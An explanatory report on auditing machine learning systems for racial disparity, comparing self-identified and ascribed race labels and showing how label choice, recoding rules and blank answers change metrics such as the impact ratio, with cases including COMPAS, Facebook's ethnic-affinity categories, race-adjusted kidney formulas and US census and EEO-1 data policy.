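# Auditing machine learning systems for race: self-identified and ascribed labels, and how the choice changes the result

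## How race is recorded and how disparities are measured

An audit for racial disparity compares how a decision-making system treats people of different races, such as which applicants a hiring tool recommends for interview or a lender's model rejects. The auditor needs a race label for each person in the data, but different sources can give different labels. A job applicant might tick "Two or More Races" on her application form, while a clerk who meets her records her as Black. A vendor's software, which estimates race from surnames and addresses, might label her White because most people who share her surname and her neighbourhood are white. The auditor then has to decide which of the three labels to use.

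It depends on what the auditor wants to find out, and nobody in the story need have made a mistake. The form holds her self-identified race, the race she reports for herself. The clerk's entry and the software's estimate are both ascribed race, which someone or something else assigns to a person. Ascribed race is observer-assigned when a human does the assigning, as the clerk did, and imputed when an algorithm does. (Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, divide the field the same way, but they keep the word "ascription" for human labellers and call the algorithmic kind "inference".)

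### A classification without a laboratory test

Race is a social classification: people in a particular place and period draw up the categories, decide who belongs in them and attach consequences to belonging. A blood test therefore couldn't settle which of the applicant's labels is right. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, note wide agreement that racial categories do not describe genetically distinct populations. Ancestry and skin colour affect how people classify one another, but they don't determine the result. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, recall two court cases from the 1920s, when US law still restricted naturalisation by race. In 1922 Takao Ozawa, who was Japanese, was denied citizenship because he was not "Caucasian". A year later the court applied a different test to Bhagat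 Singh Thind, who was born in Punjab, and denied him citizenship on the ground that he was Caucasian but not white.

Hanna and colleagues treat race as socially constructed, meaning that history could have produced different categories, but they recognize that it still has material effects. An auditor who discarded the categories would have no way to see those effects.

A column headed "race" can record any of several things, which Hanna and colleagues set out in a scheme adapted from the sociologist Wendy Roth. Racial identity is a person's own sense of her race, and researchers measure it with an open question. An applicant might answer "Trinidadian, mixed". Racial self-classification is the box she ticks on a form with a fixed list, which in the United States usually follows the federal census categories. She reports both herself, but they can differ because the list may have no box for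 the answer she would have given unprompted.

Observed race is the race that other people take a person to be. It can rest on appearance alone, as when an interviewer classifies someone at first sight, or on interaction, once the interviewer has heard an accent or read a surname. A clerk who only sees a person and a manager who only telephones them could easily disagree. Reflected race is the race a person believes others see, and the usual question is something like "What race do most people think you are?" The answer can differ from both their self-identified race and their observed race. Phenotype is physical appearance, such as skin colour, hair texture, and the shape of the nose or lips. A researcher can grade skin colour on a scale without using any racial category.

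The scheme pairs each of these with outcomes it may suit. For instance, it pairs self-classification with disease rates and population change, appearance-based observed race with racial profiling, and interaction-based observed race with discrimination at work and in housing. The reasoning is that a study should measure the form of race involved in the process it examines, and that a mismatched measure can misstate a disparity or hide part of it. This seems right as a starting point, though the evidence doesn't fit the pairings neatly. Hanna and colleagues list socioeconomic disparities under observed race and phenotype, but they also cite Howell and Emerson's comparison of five measures of race, in which a five-category self-identified measure explained more of the variation in income, housing and health than the alternatives.

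### From data to decision

An auditor also has to know which part of a system to measure. Most machine learning systems that judge people follow the same sequence of steps, called a pipeline. In hiring, for example, the pipeline starts with data, X, such as past applicants' schooling and job histories. The developer then picks a training target, Y, which is the outcome the model should learn to predict, such as whether a past recruit earned a good review after a year. Training adjusts the model, in effect a long formula, until its predictions closely fit the known outcomes. For a new applicant, the model produces an output, Ŷ ("Y-hat"), which may be a score or a yes or no. A recruiter then makes the decision, and may interview everyone above a cut-off or ignore the score.

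Disparities can arise at any of these steps, including the training target, which is easy to overlook. Andrus and Villeneuve describe a British university admissions algorithm whose designers defined aptitude partly by the quality of an applicant's school. The algorithm disadvantaged applicants from poorer or less established schools, however able they were.

In fairness research, race is a "protected attribute", written A. An auditor may need A even when the model does not use it. COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, did not take race as an input, but journalists at ProPublica found that it had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, it rated Black defendants as high-risk more often. The developer disputed the analysis, and the dispute became a founding case of research on algorithmic fairness.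 ProPublica took its race labels from the Broward County Sheriff's Office in Florida. When Hanna and colleagues asked Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, how the county had classified people, he did not know. Benthall and Haynes complain that fairness research generally assumes its data to be accurate and pays little attention to how race was recorded, and the complaint is fair in the case of COMPAS, the field's best-known dispute.

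### Measuring a disparity

Suppose 100 White and 100 Black applicants apply for the accounts job, and the system selects 60 of the White applicants and 45 of the Black applicants for interview. The selection rates are 60% and 45%. The simplest fairness metric, demographic parity, requires the rates to be equal:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

In words, the probability of a positive output is the same for a member of group a as for a member of group b. Here it misses by 15 percentage points. The impact ratio puts the same information as a fraction:

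impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

For the Black applicants, this ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires this calculation for automated hiring tools. An independent auditor must calculate the ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, and the employer must publish the results. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The denominator is the rate for the group that does best, which may not be white applicants. In one of the department's worked examples, Hispanic applicants score highest and the ratio for white applicants is 0.58.

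Demographic parity takes no account of who could do the job. Equality of opportunity does, by comparing only the people with a good true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)

Suppose 70 of the 100 White applicants would perform well, and the system picks 49 of them, along with 11 who would not. Of the 100 Black applicants, 50 would perform well, and the system picks 35 of them, along with 10 who would not. The selection rates are still 60% and 45%, so demographic parity still fails. But the system has picked 70% of the capable people in each group, so equality of opportunity holds. Whether that makes the system fair depends on Y. An employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed, and if Y is a manager's rating, it includes any prejudice the manager has. A good part of the appeal of selection rates is that they can be calculated without this information.

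Two other metrics are often used. Equality of odds requires both the false positive rate and the false negative rate to match across groups. Calibration requires that, among people with the same score, the outcome be equally common in each group.

Hanna and colleagues argue that all of these formulas treat racial groups as interchangeable and ignore the racial hierarchy that makes comparing them worthwhile. This is a strong objection to equating equal statistics with justice, but a much weaker one to using the same numbers to describe what a system does. They recommend breaking results down by group for that purpose, as long as the analyst explains where the groups came from.

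### The four-fifths rule and the two kinds of discrimination

The usual American test for an impact ratio is the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces US law on job discrimination, sets it out in guidelines that date from 1978. Under the rule, federal agencies will generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of "adverse impact", and generally not regard a higher one that way. The accounts job's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold.

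The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, while a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. With 100 applicants in each group, the gap between selection rates of 60% and 45% is about 2.1 standard errors, which is significant by conventional tests. With 20 applicants in each group, and 12 and 9 selected, the ratio is still 0.75, but the gap is less than one standard error and could easily have occurred by chance.

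In the New York department's worked tables, the ratio for Black applicants as a whole is 0.84. The lowest ratio, 0.789, is for Native American and Alaska Native women, and it is based on 7 selections out of 17 applicants. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The department lets an auditor leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the auditor gives reasons and publishes the underlying figures. The tables also omit 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. Auditors must report the number of such people, but they don't affect any ratio. The accounts applicant would have been one of them if she had left the form blank and no one had filled it in for her.

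A low ratio does not by itself establish unlawful discrimination, which comes in two forms. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of race, as when a recruiter bins an application on seeing that the applicant is Black. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms one racial group more than another without adequate justification. A model that marks applicants down for a long commute never mentions race, but it could shut out most of a segregated district. Under the EEOC guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it, normally by validating it, that is, by showing with evidence that it tracks what matters in the job. Where two procedures serve about equally well, the employer should use the one with the lesser impact. A former chair of the commission, Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription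 for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, reduces the matter to whether the screen measures what the job requires. (The commission has moved to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, though the law firm Littler notes that claims of both kinds remain available under federal and state law.)

### Checking one label against another

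All these ratios depend on the race column as recorded. To measure how far ascribed labels depart from self-identified ones, an auditor can start with discordance, the share of people whose two labels differ. But discordance alone can mislead. If 20 of 1,000 applicants self-identify as Native American, and a clerk records those 20 as White and everyone else as they self-identify, discordance is only 2%, but the clerk's records contain no Native American applicants.

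Precision and recall, which work one group at a time, catch this. For a racial group g:

precision = people ascribed g who also self-identify as g ÷ everyone ascribed g

recall = people ascribed g who also self-identify as g ÷ everyone who self-identifies as g

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 applicants self-identify as Black, and that the surname software labels 160 people Black, 144 of whom self-identify as Black. Its precision is the share of people it labels Black who self-identify that way, 144 ÷ 160, or 90%. Its recall is the share of self-identified Black applicants it labels Black, 144 ÷ 200, or 72%, so it misses 56 people. The clerk's recall for Native American applicants is zero because the clerk recorded none of those who self-identify as Native American that way.

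Both measures need a reference, which by convention is self-identification. Andrus and Villeneuve judge that self-reports are likely the most accurate labels, though also the sparsest, since many people decline to answer. Self-reporting also gives people more control over what an organisation records about them. These are reasonable grounds for the convention, but they don't show that self-reports record a person's true race, because there is no further fact to record. Both measures can be calculated equally well with the software's labels as the reference. Scoring the self-reports against those labels gives a precision of 72% and a recall of 90% for the same 144 people.

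Benthall and Haynes argue that analysts should treat any racial label as an event, something a particular person did at a particular time and place, rather than as "ground truth". Andrus and Villeneuve are confident in self-reports but accept that observers' labels can be the right ones to use where discrimination probably follows perceived race. If the self-report form is the reference, the clerk who recorded the accounts applicant as Black made an error, but the same entry may record exactly how the hiring manager perceived the applicant's race when she walked in.

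## Three questions to ask of a system: its design, its inputs and its outputs

If a racial label is an event, an auditor must find where such events enter the system. Benthall and Haynes offer a checklist for this, with one question each about the software's design, input data and output. Each question has three possible answers, lettered A, B and C.

| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the makers design the software to do? | Stay "blind" to race | Carry out a racial project | Enable users' racial projects |
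| Do the input data carry race? | Not explicitly | Explicitly, by ascription | Explicitly, by self-identification |
| Does the output carry race? | Not at all | The system ascribes race | Users read race into it |

The sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant coined the term "racial project" for something that interprets or represents race and also tries to organise or distribute resources along racial lines. A lender's map that grades Black districts as bad risks is a racial project, and so is a scholarship for Black students. Omi and Winant call a project racist if it creates or reproduces structures of domination based on race, and anti-racist if it undoes or resists them. A project can also be neither, so a B for design doesn't mean the design is racist. Hanna and colleagues count any attempt to turn race into a measurable variable as a racial project, which would include the auditor's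 own data on race.

Benthall and Haynes identify a risk for each type of software. Software that ignores race (A) can learn existing inequalities from its data and repeat them. Software that uses ascribed labels (B) encourages people to treat race as a fixed property of a person. Software that leaves race to its users (C) lets them pursue their own racial projects, good or bad.

A question can have more than one answer, because a system has both makers and users and its data can come from several places. The accounts applicant's file holds both the box she ticked and the clerk's entry, so the inputs are both B and C. The letters can also differ from one question to the next, as they do for Facebook's advertising system.

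### COMPAS

COMPAS does well on all three questions. Its scores are based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. According to ProPublica, none of the questions is about race, but one asks whether a parent was ever jailed or imprisoned, and the answer is correlated with race in the United States. The output is a number from 1 to 10, with no racial label.

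*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for 18,610 people from the Broward County Sheriff's Office and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. ProPublica also used the office's race classifications: Black, white, Hispanic, Asian and Native American, with 343 cases marked "Other". Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants (45%) as medium or high risk, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants (23%).

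Both percentages depend on the sheriff's labels, and nobody outside the office seems to know how it made them. *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, Criminal Justice Datasheets' reference page on the dataset, states that it is unclear whether race rests on self-description, an officer's impression or later processing. Hanna and colleagues report that police records can draw on self-identification, state records or observation by staff. The sociologist Pamela Oliver told them that one person's race can change between records within a single jurisdiction. The file's inputs are explicitly racial, but an auditor can't tell whether to mark them B or C, so the checklist could use a fourth box for labels of unknown origin.

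An auditor should also not treat the columns of this file as the tool's inputs. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, reports the developer's objection that the file lacks several of the risk factors COMPAS uses.

### Facebook's "ethnic affinity"

By 2016 Facebook let advertisers target users by "ethnic affinity". Fortune (2016) reported that the company used signals such as language, location and interests to assign people to four groups: African-American, Asian-American, US Hispanic and "non-multicultural". The last, the only one without a racial or ethnic name, was a default that presumably covered most white users.

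The inputs were an A, since they included no race field. The output was a B, because the system attached a racial label to each user. The design was both B and C. Benthall and Haynes regard Facebook's effort to discover and represent users' racial affiliations as a racial project, though neither a racist nor an anti-racist one. By passing the results to advertisers, Facebook also enabled the advertisers' own racial projects, including illegal ones. In 2016 two ProPublica journalists used the categories to keep some groups from seeing a housing ad, and Facebook approved the ad.

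Facebook objected that affinity was not race. A representative quoted by The Washington Times (2016) said that the people in the category "like African-American content" and that the company could not tell advertisers they were Black. The objection had some merit. In The Markup's *Facebook Quietly Ends Racial Ad Profiling* (2020), Julia Angwin, one of the two journalists, recalls that Facebook had put two of her colleagues in the African American category although neither is Black.

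Zang ran a larger test in *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*. Voters in North Carolina report their own race when they register, so Zang uploaded lists of them to Facebook's advertising tool and recorded how many each category would reach. In January 2020 the "African American (US)" category reached 43% of the Black voters on Facebook and 39% of the white ones. Because the state has many more white voters, that came to about 150,000 Black voters and 428,000 white voters. Among these two groups, the category had a recall of 43% and a precision of 26%. The figures are Facebook's rounded estimates of daily reach for one state, but the gap between the two counts is too large to be a rounding error.

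The objection is weaker for the other categories. "Hispanic (US – All)" reached 27.3% of Hispanic voters and 0.5% of everyone else. The objection also doesn't excuse an advertiser who excludes the African American category from a housing ad, since the advertiser has still chosen people by a racial label, however inaccurate. Facebook withdrew the categories in August 2020, a week after The Markup asked about a job ad for health-care workers that targeted people under 55 with "African American multicultural affinity".

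### Lists, defaults and merged groups

The question about design takes the most work to answer, because a developer who calls a system blind to race may mean only that the model has no race input. The code around the model can still use race.

An auditor can start with the list of permitted categories. Oracle ships health software with a list that runs from "American Indian or Alaska Native" down to entries such as "Fort Sill Apache", and customers can change it at any time. The auditor therefore has to read the list on the installed system, since the manual may describe a different one. Records also lose detail when they move between systems. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health records, has a vocabulary that follows federal standards under which any added category must map to one of five minimum categories. A patient whom one hospital records as Vietnamese can therefore appear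 as Asian in the next hospital's records.

Defaults are harder to spot. The lookup table of ImmPort, a repository of immunology data, has the value "Not Specified" for records that arrive without a race, which is a sensible default. A drop-down menu should not open on "White", because a clerk in a hurry will leave it there. An auditor can submit a test record with the field blank and see what the system stores. She can also count how often each value occurs, and be suspicious if the first item on the menu is more common than expected for the local population.

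The meaning of "Other" depends on what else is on the list. Mickel (2024) points out in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* that Broward County's list has no entry for Pacific Islanders, who are presumably recorded as "Other", and that "Other" has in the past stood in for Latino. When race is missing, the code may delete the record, put it in a separate category or fill in the most common value, which in most American data labels people who declined to answer as white. The auditor should read the code that handles missing values, and then compare the selection rate of people with no recorded race with everyone else's.

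Analysts also merge or drop groups, as in many studies of COMPAS. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) codes race as Black or not Black. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) keeps only people recorded as Black, Hispanic or White. A version of the COMPAS data on OpenML, a site that hosts benchmark datasets, has only two race columns, African-American and Caucasian, so a Hispanic defendant must either be absent or have a zero in both. An auditor can catch such changes by reading the script that prepares the data and counting the people in each group before and after every step.

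Merging groups doesn't always change the result much. ProPublica's published totals imply that COMPAS wrongly rated 128 of the 680 non-reoffenders who were neither Black nor white (19%) as higher risk. Merging them with the white defendants lowers the comparison rate from 23% to 22%, so the gap with Black defendants barely changes. But a reader who sees only the merged figure can't tell that this third group had the lowest rate, or check whether that holds for each group within it.

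Mickel reports larger effects from an experiment on the same data. To predict reoffending, she trained six versions of a model on different combinations of racial groups, without race as an input. Overall accuracy stayed between 67.4% and 68.0%, but the false positive rate ranged from 15.8% to 22.8% for Hispanic defendants and from 34.8% to 41.6% for Black defendants. Mickel concludes that the choice of racial categories affects who gets a correct prediction.

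The experiment supports a narrower claim, that dropping a group from the training data can matter. The models never saw race, so merging labels could not have changed their predictions, but the models did learn from different people's records. The two trained without any Black defendants wrongly flagged the fewest Black defendants, and also caught slightly fewer of the Black defendants who did reoffend. The Hispanic figures are fragile too. All the published percentages fit a test group with 57 Hispanic non-reoffenders, and if that was the number, the models ranged only from 9 people wrongly flagged to 13. A sample this small is a poor guide to how much dropping a group matters.

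### Race terms in formulas

Some formulas take race as an input and adjust the result for it, and medicine has the best-documented examples. Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which laboratories calculate from a blood test for the waste product creatinine, together with age and sex. The older formulas also had a race term:

eGFR = (result from creatinine, age and sex) × k

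Here k is 1 for most patients and a larger number for Black patients. *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) puts the increase at around 16% to 21%. A higher eGFR indicates healthier kidneys, so multiplying by k could hide severe disease. Suppose a hospital refers patients for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. A patient with a result of 18 qualifies, but if the laboratory has recorded her as Black and k is 1.16, her result becomes 20.9 and she has to wait.

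The formula's designers added the term because Black participants in their studies had higher creatinine on average. Even if that average justified the term, a patient's result still depends on who supplies the race label. If the accounts applicant went for a kidney test, her own answer of "Two or More Races" might leave her result unchanged, while a clerk's entry of "Black" would raise it by a sixth or more. Benthall and Haynes argue that racial bias is far more likely to come from human judgments about data than from an algorithmic model. They offer no count to support this, and the kidney formula fits their claim poorly, because the adjustment was in the published equation.

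A formula without the race term came out in 2021, and Oza dates the phase-out of the old equation to 2022. The AMA's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care* says that the Department of Veterans Affairs told its laboratories to switch by April 2022, and that most reported doing so. The US transplant network also required hospitals to submit corrections for Black patients already on the waiting list, and Oza reports that the change helped more of them get access to transplants.

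Other formulas have changed more slowly. In spring 2025 the trade magazine For The Record cited a count of 48 clinical calculators that had included race, only seven of which had dropped it. The seven include calculators for kidney function, lung function and the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. In New York City, the seven health systems in CERCA, a coalition against race adjustment in clinical algorithms, had removed race from one of their three priority algorithms by the time of an evaluation covering 2021 to 2023. Race also persists in prescribing guidance and medical devices, according to Pharmacy Times' *Race-Based Medicine in the Modern Era* (2026). By November 2026, when KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) appeared, a growing number of specialties and institutions, though not all, had moved away from tools that use race.

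An auditor therefore can't assume that a hospital runs the current version. In its toolkit for hospitals, the Digital Medicine Society recommends starting with an inventory of the institution's race-based algorithms, and points to public repositories that list known ones. For each tool on the inventory, the auditor can read the formula or, if the vendor won't disclose it, enter the same patient twice and change only the race. The tool uses race if the result changes, but even if it doesn't, the tool may still use something correlated with race, such as a postcode.

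### Fairness constraints and separate thresholds

Software can also use race to reduce a disparity. A fairness constraint is a rule that keeps results for different groups close together, and the software needs race labels to apply it. In June 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department, under terms that provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026. Meta agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe or relate to legally protected characteristics. It also built a Variance Reduction System, which compares the people eligible to see a housing ad with those who actually see it and narrows the gap. The system does this by sex and by "estimated race/ethnicity", according to IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit*. So after withdrawing one set of inferred racial labels,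 the company began using another for the opposite purpose. On the checklist, the new system is a racial project with an anti-racist aim.

An auditor can find a constraint by checking the model's training objective, and any step that re-ranks its output, for terms that refer to a group. She should also find out which labels the constraint uses, because Meta's system, for example, may equalise delivery across estimated groups and still leave a gap between people who identify as Black and those who identify as white.

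Separate thresholds for each racial group are simpler. An employer might interview White applicants who score 70 or more and Black applicants who score 65 or more. The thresholds are often stored in a settings file, so someone who reads only the model will miss them. Plotting decisions against scores for each group reveals them, because the switch from rejection to interview happens at different scores.

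A variant is harder to see because it applies the same threshold to everyone but calculates the score differently by race. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* converts raw COMPAS scores into probabilities of reoffending with a model that includes race, so defendants of different races with the same raw score can get different probabilities. Researchers can do this to make the estimates accurate for each group. If a court's own software did it, that would be disparate treatment, and the court would need a legal justification.

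### Recording where a label came from

The code shows where a system uses a label, but not how the label was assigned. Benthall and Haynes want every racial classification in a dataset to carry a note of who made it, when and under what circumstances. These notes would help an analyst understand the distribution of labels. For example, a county whose clerks record anyone with a Black parent as Black will have more Black residents on file than a county that lets people choose "multiracial", even if the populations are identical.

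Mickel's later proposal, CIRCSheets, is a questionnaire for whoever builds or reuses a dataset. Its 25 questions cover the categories and the reasons for choosing them, who assigns people to them, the country or culture they come from, how people with more than one identity are treated, and the background of the developers. Some questions are easy to overlook, such as whether "Hispanic" takes priority over "Black" when a person is both. Mickel filled in a sheet for the COMPAS data. Many of her answers are some form of "unclear" or "unknown", and only the Sheriff's Office could supply the missing information.

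A CIRCSheet describes a whole dataset, whereas Benthall and Haynes want a note for each label. A note for each label is useful when the labels come from different sources, as in a personnel file where most people ticked a box and a clerk filled in the blanks. The example below has one column for the clerk's entry for the accounts applicant, which uses invented details, and another for a Black defendant in ProPublica's file.

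| Entry | Accounts applicant | COMPAS defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Black | African-American |
| Kind of label | Observer-assigned | Unknown |
| Who assigned it | Reception clerk | Unknown; the Sheriff's Office supplied it |
| When | 3 March 2026, on arrival for interview | Unknown |
| Options | Seven, including "Two or More Races"; one choice | Five named groups and "Other"; one per person |
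| Circumstances | Clerk saw her and spoke to her briefly, but did not ask | Unknown |
| Rule for blanks | Clerk must choose | Unknown |
| Later changes | None | None by ProPublica; some researchers recode as "Black" or "not Black" |
| Other labels on file | "Two or More Races" (self-identified, application form, 24 February 2026); White (imputed, vendor's software, 25 February 2026) | None |

The clerk could fill in the first column in a minute on the day, but nobody could reconstruct it three years later. It gives the clerk's role instead of a name, which is enough for an audit. Benthall and Haynes warn that someone could always obtain racial data and use them against the people they describe, and a fuller record slightly increases that risk.

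### The same letters with different disparities

Neither the checklist nor the record measures a disparity. A lottery that released defendants at random would get the same three As as COMPAS, and only ProPublica's separate count of errors shows the difference between them.

By Zang's figures for Facebook, an advertiser who excluded the "African American (US)" category in January 2020 would still have reached 57% of Black voters and 61% of white voters, an impact ratio of 0.93. One who excluded "Hispanic (US – All)" would have reached 72.7% of Hispanic voters and 99.5% of other voters, a ratio of 0.73. The two categories get identical letters on the checklist, but if the four-fifths rule applied to advertising, only the second exclusion would fail it.

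After Facebook withdrew both categories, advertisers could still use an interest called "African-American Culture". In January 2021 it covered 37% of Black voters and 8% of white voters, so excluding it would have given a ratio of 0.68. On these numbers, advertisers could exclude Black users more effectively with this interest than with the racial category Facebook had removed.

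## Race as people report it themselves

Zang checked Facebook's categories against the race voters reported for themselves, but self-identified labels are also produced in several steps. A person reads a question and picks from the listed answers, and an analyst later sorts the answers into groups. A change at any of these steps can move the same person from one group to another.

### From a question to a group

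US census forms have one question about whether a person is Hispanic or Latino and a separate one about race. Many Latinos find that none of the listed races fits them and choose "Some other race". According to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, this became so common that it made discrimination law harder to enforce.

The categories used also affect how people are counted. Federal rules from 1997 define White to include people with origins in the Middle East or North Africa, so a woman from an Egyptian family who writes "Egyptian" on the form is counted as White even if she doesn't consider herself White. Also, one member of a household usually completes the census form for everyone at the address, so a parent may have chosen a teenager's "self-identified" race.

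Most of the discretion comes afterwards, when an analyst needs one group per person. The accounts applicant's form allowed a single choice, and she ticked "Two or More Races". Suppose that another form had let her choose several answers, and that she had ticked Black, White and Hispanic. These are some of the rules an analyst could apply:

| Recoding rule | Her group |
|---|---|
| Hispanic takes priority over any race | Hispanic |
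| Several ticks make a separate group | Two or More Races |
| Black takes priority over any other answer | Black |
| A person belongs to every group she ticked | Black, White and Hispanic |
| A person is split equally between her ticks | One third in each |
| Only people with a single tick stay in the data | None |

US employers report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC on the EEO-1 form, which classifies Hispanic employees as Hispanic whatever their race and puts anyone else with more than one race in "Two or More Races". If an analyst instead counts people in every group they report, the groups overlap and the usual tests of statistical significance don't apply.

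The rule for classifying people who tick more than one race can decide whether a tool passes. In the accounts job, the system selected 60 of 100 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.75. Suppose another 20 applicants ticked Black and another race, and the system selected 14 of them. If the auditor counts them as Black, the selection rate for Black applicants becomes 59 out of 120, or 49%. The impact ratio rises to 0.82, which is above the four-fifths threshold, even though the system's decisions haven't changed.

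How an audit handles people who report more than one race or ethnicity affects Native Americans most. According to KFF's *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Identity in Federal Data* (2024), 81% of American Indian and Alaska Native people identify with more than one racial or ethnic group, compared with 21% of white people and 18% of Black people. An analyst who kept only single answers would drop four in five American Indian and Alaska Native people and would probably have too few left to test.

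Even national totals depend on such decisions. Between 2010 and 2020, the number of Americans recorded in the census with two or more races rose from 9 million (2.9% of the population) to 33.8 million (10.2%). The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to better question design, coding and processing (Contreras, 2026, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*).

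### The federal standard

Most American lists of racial categories are based on Statistical Policy Directive 15. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, drew it up in 1977 to make race data consistent across the federal government. According to OMB (2023), the main reason was the government's duty to enforce civil rights laws.

Until the middle of the 20th century, census enumerators mostly assigned race themselves, following rules such as classifying anyone with both Black and white ancestry as Black. The 1997 revision of Directive 15 made self-identification the preferred method for federal data and allowed people to choose more than one race. It still permitted observers to assign race where asking wasn't practical.

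A second revision, in 2024, merged the two questions into one: "What is your race and/or ethnicity?" Respondents can choose all that apply from seven categories, including "Hispanic or Latino" and a new one, "Middle Eastern or North African". The government no longer has to classify people in the new category as White. Research by the Census Bureau suggested that the combined question would match people's own identities better, but some researchers feared that it would make the count of Afro-Latinos less accurate, because they may tick only one of the two boxes that describe them. The Census Bureau (2024) listed this group for further research.

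OMB has twice delayed the deadline for agencies' plans to adopt the new question, from September 2025 to March 2026 and then to March 2027. (Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) gives these as the dates for implementing the standard, but Michigan Public reports that they apply only to the plans.) Agencies have until 28 September 2029 to change the forms themselves. In May 2026 the Census Bureau dropped its plan to use the combined question in the 2027 American Community Survey, its largest survey.

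Auditors will therefore see data collected under both standards for years, sometimes in the same file. If an employer switches forms halfway through a hiring round, some applicants of Middle Eastern descent will be in the White group and others in a group of their own, and the selection rate for White applicants can change for that reason alone. An experiment that the Census Bureau planned to run in the Current Population Survey from November 2025 should make the size of the effect clearer. The Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on the Current Population Survey and SPD15* (2025) describes it as a comparison of answers under the 1997 and 2024 standards.

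### Two proposals to stop asking

In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to leave race and ethnicity off the 2030 census. Every census since 1790 has recorded race in some form. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the count "should be colorblind" and calls race an immaterial personal characteristic. The bureau also expects a shorter form to encourage more people to respond. The Population Association of America and Association of Population Centers (2026) reply that the form is already extremely short, and that people's willingness to write in details of their background shows they don't mind the question.

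The rule was still a proposal in early December 2026. The comment period closed on 2 November with nearly 150,000 submissions, most of them opposed (The Census Project, *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors*, 2026). Commenters are not a representative sample of the public, so these submissions are weak evidence of general opinion. The bureau must send Congress the census topics by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions a year later, according to the campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026). Lawsuits are likely, and a new administration could reverse the plan in 2029.

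The American Community Survey could still ask about race, but it is a sample, and analysts use the full census count to check and weight samples. In Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions*, Terri Ann Lowenthal, a former congressional staff director for census oversight, says that the survey's race data are not detailed enough to enforce civil rights laws. An auditor needs local detail to compare a lender's applicants with the surrounding neighbourhood, or to use BISG, which estimates race from surname and address using census data.

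The bureau could try to fill the gap from government records, as it already does in some of its work. The proposal doesn't explain how the bureau would produce detailed counts, or whether records would replace people's own answers. If they did, some of the national benchmark would shift from self-identified to ascribed race, and auditors would have trouble telling how much.

The EEOC has proposed ending the EEO-1 report. Since 1966, private employers with at least 100 workers and federal contractors with at least 50 have had to report each year how many people of each sex and race they employ in ten broad job categories. On 21 July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to rescind this requirement. The vote opened a 30-day comment period, and the rescission still needs final approval (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The commission's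 majority considers the data unnecessary for enforcement and not worth the burden. The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, also argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to diversify their workforces.

Ending EEO-1 data collection would affect hiring audits mainly indirectly. The form counts employees and has no data on applicants, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from it. But *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC has used the forms to set its enforcement priorities and inform some investigations. The form also gives employers a reason to ask about race, and without it some would presumably stop. New York City's rule on hiring tools takes its racial categories from the EEO-1, so the city would have to take them from another source.

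### Blank answers

Many people refuse to answer or skip the question when a form asks their race. Others are never asked, because the organisation chose not to ask or because the law forbids it, as it does for most American lenders outside the mortgage business.

Blank answers barely distort an impact ratio if, within each group, the people who answer are selected at the same rate as the people who don't. If those rates differ, the distortion can be large. Suppose that 20 of the 100 Black applicants for the accounts job leave the race question blank, perhaps because earlier rejections have made them wary, and that the system selects only 4 of them. The recorded data then include 41 selections among 80 Black applicants, or 51%, and the impact ratio is 0.85 instead of 0.75.

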